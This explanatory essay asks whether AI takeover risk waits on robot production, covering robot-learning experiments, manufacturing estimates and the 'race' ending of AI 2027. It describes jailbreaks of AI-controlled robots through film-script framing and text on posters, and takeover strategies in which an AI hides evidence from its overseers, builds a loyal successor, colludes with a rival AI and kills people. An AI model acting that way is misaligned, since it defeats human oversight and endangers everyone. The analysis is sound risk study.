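The American company Physical Intelligence has tested whether its π0.7 model can transfer its skills to new machines. The model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they controlled that robot remotely for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

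The same model struggled to work out an unfamiliar task alone. It cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer in 5% of attempts without instructions and 95% with human guidance, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). It also couldn't complete a long job, such as making toast, from a single command.

These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a much smarter AI could get more out of today's robots. A person's step-by-step advice raised success from 5% to 95%, and a much smarter AI could presumably give such advice to thousands of robots at once. Binder (2026) also argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that hardware isn't the main obstacle, since people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and have later used them for surgery.

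The shirt-folding result, however, is slight evidence that progress would be slower. The human operators already knew how to fold shirts but did no better than π0.7 on their first attempts with the robot. An intelligent controller may therefore need practice with each new machine, and some machines may be too clumsy for the job however well it controls them. Epoch AI found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, although a robot can partly make up for this by working 20 hours a day.

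It is hard to tell how quickly the field is advancing overall. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, found that results are hard to compare because researchers use different measures and test procedures. It is also sometimes unclear whether a task is new to the model. The Decoder found that π0.7's training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is similar to the sweet-potato task.

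### Project Fetch

A general-purpose AI can also help people control a robot by writing ordinary software for it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test of this. Eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude.

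The work had three phases. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read data from its camera and laser distance sensor (lidar), and write their own program to steer it. Finally, they had to program it to find and fetch the ball without a human driver.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was connecting to the robot, where the other team believed a false claim it found online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organizers. Claude's team came close to getting the robot to fetch the ball by itself, but its control of the ball wasn't precise enough.

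The team without Claude did a few things faster, including writing its steering program. Claude's team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds without noticing that the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer caught the robot before it hit anyone.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't give a precise estimate of Claude's benefit. The participants also used Claude every day in their jobs, so those who lost it may have struggled more than other programmers would have. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

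A 2026 follow-up largely removed the human programmers. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 into the robot, gave the model a starting prompt, and then only approved its commands and let it move on to the next task. The table covers the four tasks that both human teams had finished, but the code totals cover each team's whole project.

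| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks | Lines of code in total |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Before the original experiment, Anthropic tested whether the Claude model of the time could do the work alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, a newer model did that and more in minutes, although Anthropic hadn't made a special effort to improve its robotics skills. The newer model could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball toward the starting point, but it still failed to fetch it because it didn't correct its movements well enough when the ball went off course. A researcher with more robotics experience successfully programmed the complete task.

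The experiments are good evidence that AI could quickly learn to operate unfamiliar machines, including any robots it gained access to. They are weaker evidence that it could do difficult physical work, because this robot came with software for walking and balancing. Claude also had permission to connect to the robot, whereas a hostile AI might first have to get past a factory's security.

### How fast people could build robots

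Better software can reach every existing robot within days, but new robots need factories and parts. Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would be enormous, so money would hardly limit production. They assumed that people would still run the factories, without help from the new robots or a superintelligence to plan the expansion.

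Converting car factories is one of the quickest ways to start making robots in Western countries. Building a new factory there usually takes two years or more, but manufacturers can refit a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles. In China, a well-funded company could build a new factory in 6 to 9 months, so conversion would save little time.

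Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, a plant the size of Ford's could make about 270,000 humanoids a year, and making 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 37 such plants. They estimate these factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, a small share of the world's car industry workforce.

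Robot makers would run out of parts much sooner than factory space. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The entire current output of the two scarcest kinds would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, less than the capacity of two of those converted plants.

Reducers are still much easier to make than advanced chips, so their manufacturers could expand quickly. Denain and Rivière think a sudden surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. They give these estimates of yearly production at the end of 2030, assuming that the surge comes at the end of 2027:

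| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Very hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | More than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | More than 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

If robots became capable only after superintelligence arrived, production could take about three years to reach several million humanoids a year. A superintelligence might shorten this by designing robots with fewer scarce parts. Many jobs don't need legs or complicated hands, and the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. But someone would still have to install the machines that cut the gears, and much of the first year would go into building capacity.

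### The industrial explosion

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect the growth of physical production to speed up in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A mechanic with an earpiece could follow expert instructions for a machine she had never seen, and an AI manager could reorganize a whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. This stage would need very few robots, but many people would have to accept an AI's directions, most of them presumably as ordinary employees.

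In the second stage, robots take over the physical work too. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories using current physical technology could then reproduce themselves about once a year. This means reproducing the whole system, including the plants that make the motors, metals and chips. A factory that only assembles robots from bought parts would have to stop when its suppliers ran out.

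The third stage involves nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger objects. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, covers a case for physical industry doubling every week. The yearly estimate deserves much more weight than the weekly one because it relies on known machines, and nobody has built a general-purpose nanotechnology factory.

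Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also estimated a doubling time of about a year, using a different method. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses. He added the cost of robots and chips to replace human labor, then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it used its output to expand.

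Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories are of little use without workers. An automated economy could also build the robots to staff its factories. Binder estimates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. Even allowing for construction time, the fastest-growing version would double in well under two years.

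Binder's estimate is cautious in some ways, because it assumes no new technology and uses production methods designed for human workers. But it also assumes that AI can already operate robots well enough to do every necessary job. The tables show how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but not whether AI has that ability or how soon anyone could build such an economy.

Binder thinks the economy's overall production would at first take several years to double, because there are so few robots and machine tools today. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. That is faster than most of Epoch AI's range, but Binder assumes help from AGI, which Denain and Rivière leave out.

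AI research effort would grow much faster than the number of machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimate that if current trends lasted until AI contributed as much research effort as people, AI's contribution would then grow at least 25-fold a year. If the number of robots meanwhile doubled each year, AI research effort per robot would grow more than twelvefold a year. New technology could then speed up production, but extra research would become less and less useful for machines already running at their physical limits.

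### From 100,000 robots to a billion

A simple calculation shows how much the doubling time matters. The time needed to go from one number of robots to another is

years = log₂(robots wanted ÷ robots at the start) ÷ doublings per year.

Going from 100,000 capable robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. Starting with 10 million cuts this to 6.6 doublings.

| Doublings per year | Years from 100,000 to 1 billion | Years from 10 million to 1 billion |
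|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for buyers who don't need the robots to do useful work. Denain and Rivière's wartime examples are better guides to how fast production could grow. At its fastest during the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year (about 1.5 doublings), and production of tanks grew nearly 4.5-fold (about 2.2 doublings). None of the cases they list is close to four doublings a year.

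The wartime growth also depended on taking factories and workers from other industries. Robot makers could do the same at first, but 13 doublings would require their suppliers to grow as well. Two doublings a year is therefore reasonable for the first few years of a determined effort. Keeping up that pace until there were a billion robots would be unprecedented, and would probably require robots to do much of the building.

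Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2029 and ordinary factories produce 10 million capable robots by the end of 2033. At one doubling a year, the total would reach a billion in mid-2040. Two doublings a year would bring the date forward to spring 2037, and four to autumn 2035. Making the first 1% of those robots takes four years, so a faster start could matter as much as faster doubling later.

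A billion robots is also an arbitrary target. That is more than one for every four workers in the world, and an AI might need far fewer for any particular aim.

### What could slow the growth

Raw materials are unlikely to run short early on. A billion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would total 60 million tons, about 3% of the world's yearly steel output. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. If governments then refused to burn more coal and gas, he thinks production would double about every two years instead of every year.

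Electricity could slow things down earlier. A billion robots using an average of 500 watts each would need about a seventh of the electricity the world generates now, and the factories, metalworks and data centers behind them would need much more than the robots themselves. Robots would also have to compete for power and chips with the AI systems that control them.

Dependence on specialized suppliers, many of them in China, is a more immediate problem. MERICS reports that China made about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, and Chinese reducer makers, robot assemblers and customers work close together. A superintelligence in an American data center would therefore depend on Chinese suppliers, or on American companies that might need years to replace them. A trade ban could slow an industrial explosion in the United States without slowing one in China.

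Permits and safety rules would also cause delays. Binder doubts that they could stop the process everywhere, because a country that allowed robots would grow richer and stronger than one that refused. With output doubling yearly, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with him, describes output as still doubling roughly every year under heavy regulation. That is plausible if the rules only add costs to automated factories, but less so if they stop companies building them, as governments that feared losing control of AI might choose to do.

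Demand will depend on whether robots can do useful work cheaply. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If the robot worked 20 hours a day at a fifth of human speed, which is within the range Epoch AI reports, it would do four hours of human work a day and pay for itself in about eight months. That would still be an excellent investment, but neither figure includes repairs, supervision or the cost of mistakes. Vietnam Investment Review reports the International Federation of Robotics' view that humanoids often still need remote human operators and lack a strong business case, particularly in industry.

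A few jobs that robots can't do might also limit overall production. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving workers over from the other 19 would allow production to grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That is only about 4.3 doublings, so robots would have to learn the remaining tasks long before production grew 10,000-fold, which he expects them to do. His argument also depends on people being able to switch jobs, which would be hard if the remaining tasks, such as repairing chip factory equipment, required years of training.

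Most of these obstacles would delay growth by years rather than prevent it, and they would matter less if companies had already built many capable robots for their own reasons.

### Dangerous instructions to existing robots

Even a few robots can add to the danger. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, and colleagues in the United States tested whether people could get AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things using text alone. The robots refused openly harmful commands such as "hit that person", but their safeguards failed when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script.

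*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a trial in which a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places to put an explosive device. Barez doesn't give success rates there, and choosing a place for a bomb is easier than getting one and putting it there. People wrote the prompts, so the trial shows how someone could misuse a robot but gives little evidence about whether an AI would choose to do harm itself. But a hostile AI could write such prompts too, and could then use another company's robot without breaking into its software.

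Prompts can also reach a robot through its camera. Alt and colleagues describe real-world trials in which text on posters and bags got past the safeguards of AI-controlled robots. They add that shutting down a large fleet could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the owner switch the robots off remotely but also give attackers a way in.

Robot companies are starting to share the same AI models, so one weakness could affect many machines. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other robot companies (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers upload data from their own robots, adapt a model to their task and run it on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. This saves each company from building its own AI, but an attacker who broke into such a service might be able to affect robots in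 several industries at once.

Barez recommends safety measures that work even when the AI's judgment fails, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. A brake that software couldn't override would still work if a hostile AI took control of the robot, but it would offer less protection once robots were skilled enough to remove each other's brakes.

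## Which harms must wait for machines and which need not

A shortage of robots delays only the harms that require them. An AI could do some damage with software alone, and more by getting people to act for it. Exterminating humanity would probably require an economy of machines that can run without people, which would take years to build. So even if human extinction is many years off, there could still be harms that are urgent to prevent.

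### Harm through software alone

Theft, fraud, outages and manipulation need neither robots nor superintelligence. Theft already happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. RAND researchers expect AI misbehavior to become a normal risk for companies and governments, with incidents ranging from minor mistakes to physical damage.

Software can also kill people through machines that already exist. An attack that stopped a city's water pumps or a region's power stations could kill people before 2030 if many operators relied on the same flawed software and couldn't restore service quickly. The speed of recovery probably affects the death toll more than the shared flaw does. Hospitals have generators for short power cuts, but few places could cope with one that lasted months. Spare parts, manual controls and trained repair crews therefore limit the harm even when nobody can keep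 the attacker out.

To manipulate people on a large scale before 2030, AI would have to change what many of them do without provoking a reaction that undid the effect. The persuasion experiments of 2026 give only mixed evidence that it could. The AI Futures Project wasn't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so it left that kind of persuasion out of *AI 2027*.

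### Harm that needs human helpers

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organization, and the Munich Security Conference asked senior leaders to respond to a fictional pandemic. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes the scenario, in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a new enterovirus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. The organizers chose those numbers for the exercise and not as a forecast, but NTI called such misuse of AI a plausible near-term risk.

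In this story, people supply both the motive and the physical work. For something like it to happen before 2030, a group would need a laboratory, materials, an AI that could provide the skills the group lacked, and some luck in getting past the AI's safeguards and the authorities. It wouldn't need superintelligence, robots or an AI with aims of its own. Sixty million deaths would be less than 1% of the world's population, far short of the extinction that RAND studied.

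An AI with its own aims could use helpers who didn't know they were helping. Eli Lifland said on AXRP that such an AI might prefer to stay inside the company that built it, because the leading companies control most of the advanced chips. An escaped copy would have little computing power and would fall behind the AIs still inside. An AI that stayed could influence the company's decisions first and then the government's, as more officials came to rely on its advice.

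To take over institutions this way before 2030, an AI would have to be far more capable than today's by about 2028 and have goals its makers didn't intend. Officials would also have to hand over important decisions quickly, without seeing convincing evidence of those goals. These conditions are demanding, but none requires a new factory. The speed of adoption is probably the most disputed. Lifland thinks officials who saw their colleagues getting much more done with AI would feel pressure to use it too, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to wait until a system has proved itself in less important work.

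An AI could also threaten people into helping it. Lifland described another writer's scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon before it can manage without people, then gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. He thought an escaped AI would find this harder than gaining power from inside a company. Still, an AI's need for human workers wouldn't necessarily protect most people, since the AI might need only some of them.

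### Machines that run without people

Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing its own population even if every human died. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer listed four requirements for AI to cause human extinction. A self-sufficient AI would meet the last one, the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

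Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thought in January that AI that doesn't need humans was plausible within 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years and could well happen sooner, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

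Lee bases this partly on sidewalk robots from the company Starship, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The robots needed no major hardware breakthrough, but they still aren't common. He also doubts that a robot needing factory repairs every week would be worth buying. He expects companies to keep choosing cheap specialized machines that do 95–99% of a job and paying a person to do the rest.

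Chip factories are a particularly hard case. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on the unwritten knowledge that chipmaking requires, and that a very intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. A superintelligence might well learn faster than Lee's imagined survivors, but it would have to learn thousands of linked processes, and some mistakes would ruin equipment that only another working factory could replace.

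Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants someone to track this number, because if it fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group of people who had joined it willingly or under threat. Lee doubts that it could fall that far, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there.

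Lee expects self-sufficient AI much later than Cotra does. Even so, he accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society, including its physical production, a decade or more before robots can replace people. It would do this by giving instructions to willing workers who wear cameras and earpieces, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

For ordinary machines to make AI self-sufficient before 2030, superintelligence would have to arrive almost immediately. Within about two years, it would then have to get good robots built in large numbers and automate the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on. That looks very unlikely. Cotra also considers a shortcut, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory research to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, while Lee thinks it could take decades.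 No existing technology comes close, so forecasts depend almost entirely on how much the forecaster thinks a superintelligence could discover.

Extinction may not require that shortcut. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI uses more familiar means: it takes over a country, builds up robots, and then releases biological weapons. *AI 2027* follows roughly the same order.

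### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

In the more pessimistic of the scenario's two endings, staff at a fictional American company called OpenBrain find signs that their best AI is working against them. The company is two months ahead of its Chinese rival at the time.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the AI |
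| November 2027 | The AI completes a successor that is loyal to it, and OpenBrain starts using the new system |
| December 2027 | Humans have their last plausible chance to keep control of their future |
| 2028 | The United States and China open special economic zones, where AI directs people building factories. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to serve their own interests through a shared successor. Robot zones spread around the world |
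| Early 2030 | The robots run out of room and expand into areas where people live |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors |

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and could plausibly attempt a coup. It holds back because people could probably still switch it off if they tried. Instead it gives excellent advice, trades favors and keeps alarming evidence from reaching the oversight committee. The AI Futures Project argues that the story would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

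People lose control while they are still physically able to stop the AI. They don't stop it, because they trust it and fear falling behind China. By the time they might change their minds, the AI has also gained weapons and factories.

The robot build-up is one of the story's more doubtful parts. Production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, only one year after superintelligence arrives. Denain and Rivière, who assumed no help from superintelligence, thought 5–10 million humanoids a year would be ambitious even after a three-year surge. The AI Futures Project counts other kinds of robots as well as humanoids, and has a superintelligence design them and plan the conversion of existing factories. It estimates that the zones' economy would take about a year to double if they had to supply themselves, and less because they can trade with everyone else. For comparison, it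 notes that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year.

The zones would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030 if production doubled every year from the end of 2028, or about 60 million if it doubled every six months. Cotra and Lee think tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, so either total could be enough for self-sufficiency, provided that each robot can replace about one worker and the right robots are in the right places.

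Astral Codex Ten gives the same reason for the date of the killing. AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. When asked on AXRP in August 2026 why a superintelligence would wait more than two years, Lifland said it would lose little by waiting and would want to be extremely sure that it could support itself. The main danger of waiting would be that people took back control, which the AI in the story considers very unlikely.

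Lifland admitted that the group hadn't thought much about the exact timing, and that it might be odd for the AI to be so sure of its control over people but so unsure of its own industrial base. He now thinks it less than 50% likely that an AI in this position would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. On that view, humans could lose control in 2027 without the mass killing ever following.

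If the build-up took twice as long, the killing would move from mid-2030 to the end of 2032, but the committee would still vote in October 2027 and the AI would still gain the government's trust that winter. A physical limit can therefore delay the deaths by years without delaying the point of no return.

Slower robot production could still help, but only if someone discovered the deception. In a version of the story where officials discovered it in the middle of 2028, they would have a better chance of shutting down an AI that didn't yet have an army of drones. The shortage of machines would then delay the point of no return too.

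### Adding the lag to the arrival date

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, from Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI's progress toward superintelligence, such as limited computing power, from those that slow its effect on the economy, such as regulations and the time needed to build factories. *The industrial explosion* likewise predicts that physical growth will start after the intelligence explosion and be slower at first.

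The table below illustrates how the two delays add up and is not a forecast. The lags of 3.3, 6.6 and 13.3 years are how long it would take to reach a billion robots under different assumptions about the starting number and doubling rate. Superintelligence is assumed to arrive on the last day of the year shown.

| Superintelligence arrives | No lag | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
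| End of 2027 | End of 2027 | 2031 | 2034 | 2041 |
| End of 2030 | End of 2030 | 2034 | 2037 | 2044 |
| End of 2047 | End of 2047 | 2051 | 2054 | 2061 |

The "no lag" column applies to harms that need only software or willing helpers, and some of those could come sooner because they don't need superintelligence. Every other date in the table is after 2030. The killing in *AI 2027* comes a little earlier than the table's 2031 because the AI in that scenario doesn't wait for a billion robots.

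For someone who expects superintelligence soon, the lag adds more uncertainty than the arrival date. Moving the arrival of superintelligence from 2027 to 2030 changes each date by three years, while the choice of lag changes it by up to 13. The bottom row uses the 50% date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and probably overstates the lag, because capable robots may already be common by then.

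### When the risk becomes concrete

Someone who says AI can't kill everyone before 2035 and someone who says people could lose control of it in 2028 may expect all the same events in between. They disagree about whether the risk becomes concrete when people get hurt or when they lose the power to prevent that harm.

For a takeover, the better date to use is when people lose that power, because a warning is useless once they can no longer act on it. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about existential risks in general. Ord used climate change as an example, since its effects may come long after the last chance to prevent them.

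The date of injury is more useful for harms that leave people in charge. After a wave of AI fraud or a power cut, governments can punish those responsible and companies can fix their software, so the first incident, though disastrous for its victims, helps everyone else prepare for the next.

Nobody can observe the point of no return directly, which is one problem with using it. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a patient AI might spend decades gathering resources and making people dependent on it. If so, a peaceful decade would prove little. But someone could use the same reasoning in any year to claim that it was already too late, and no amount of good behavior by AI could prove them wrong.

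People can check whether operators could still shut a system down, whether they would find out if they needed to, and whether they would agree to do it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, operators at the end of 2027 could probably still shut the AI down, but they would not find out that they needed to and would not agree to do it. Someone who checked only whether the AI had robots would think the danger was still far away.

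### Whether a delay gives people time to respond

On a more hopeful reading, a delay of several years would be extremely valuable. A company can copy software in secret, but it can't easily hide the production of a million robots a month, or the mines and power stations that supply it. Governments could guard the scarce parts of the process, such as chip factories, laboratories and the makers of precision gears. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises on AI and biological threats, whose proposals include better disease surveillance, early warning systems and monitoring for the spread of dangerous capabilities.

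Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives new powers to only one side. *AI 2027* forecasts cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, so he thinks people should also have much better protection against disease by then. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He thinks the attempt to kill humans in *AI 2027* is far from certain to succeed, though he doesn't expect a clean victory for humans.

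Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly AI and a well-prepared company could defeat any particular attack, but objects that there may be no friendly AI of similar strength. In the scenario, the most capable systems all have the wrong goals, and they would also design the filters and sensors. They could do that work badly or steer money toward projects that wouldn't get in their way.

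Tom Davidson of Forethought was more optimistic in the same discussion. He thought that if physical construction delays a takeover by several years, a friendly AI that was six months behind could still catch up. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long a lag during an intelligence explosion, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the weaker one hadn't considered. Slow construction strengthens Davidson's case only if the company with the friendly AI survives and can still build things during the delay.

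Davidson also proposed a way to catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list. It would be suspicious if the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because employees couldn't tell an evil AI from one that merely had different priorities. He compared them to members of the public who want limits on OpenAI's power and can see that the company hasn't adopted their favorite reforms, but can't agree on what that proves.

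Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that a few worried employees would achieve little, but that a whole company determined to build defenses might have a real effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China.

An AI that expected suspicion would also try to avoid causing any. Cold Takes cites Bostrom's idea of a superintelligence that never attempts a takeover humans could detect and stop. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see the robot factories, but most people consider them good news. The public stops listening to experts because the disasters they warned about haven't happened. Inspectors at a gear factory or a port could count every robot and still report nothing wrong, because the government would have approved them all.

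The delay is therefore most useful for defenses that don't depend on the suspect AI. Before superintelligence exists, people could install air filters, expand disease monitoring and fit robots with brakes that software can't override. Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival would leave more time for such work. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, people will have finished very little of this work and may have to ask the AI to do the rest.
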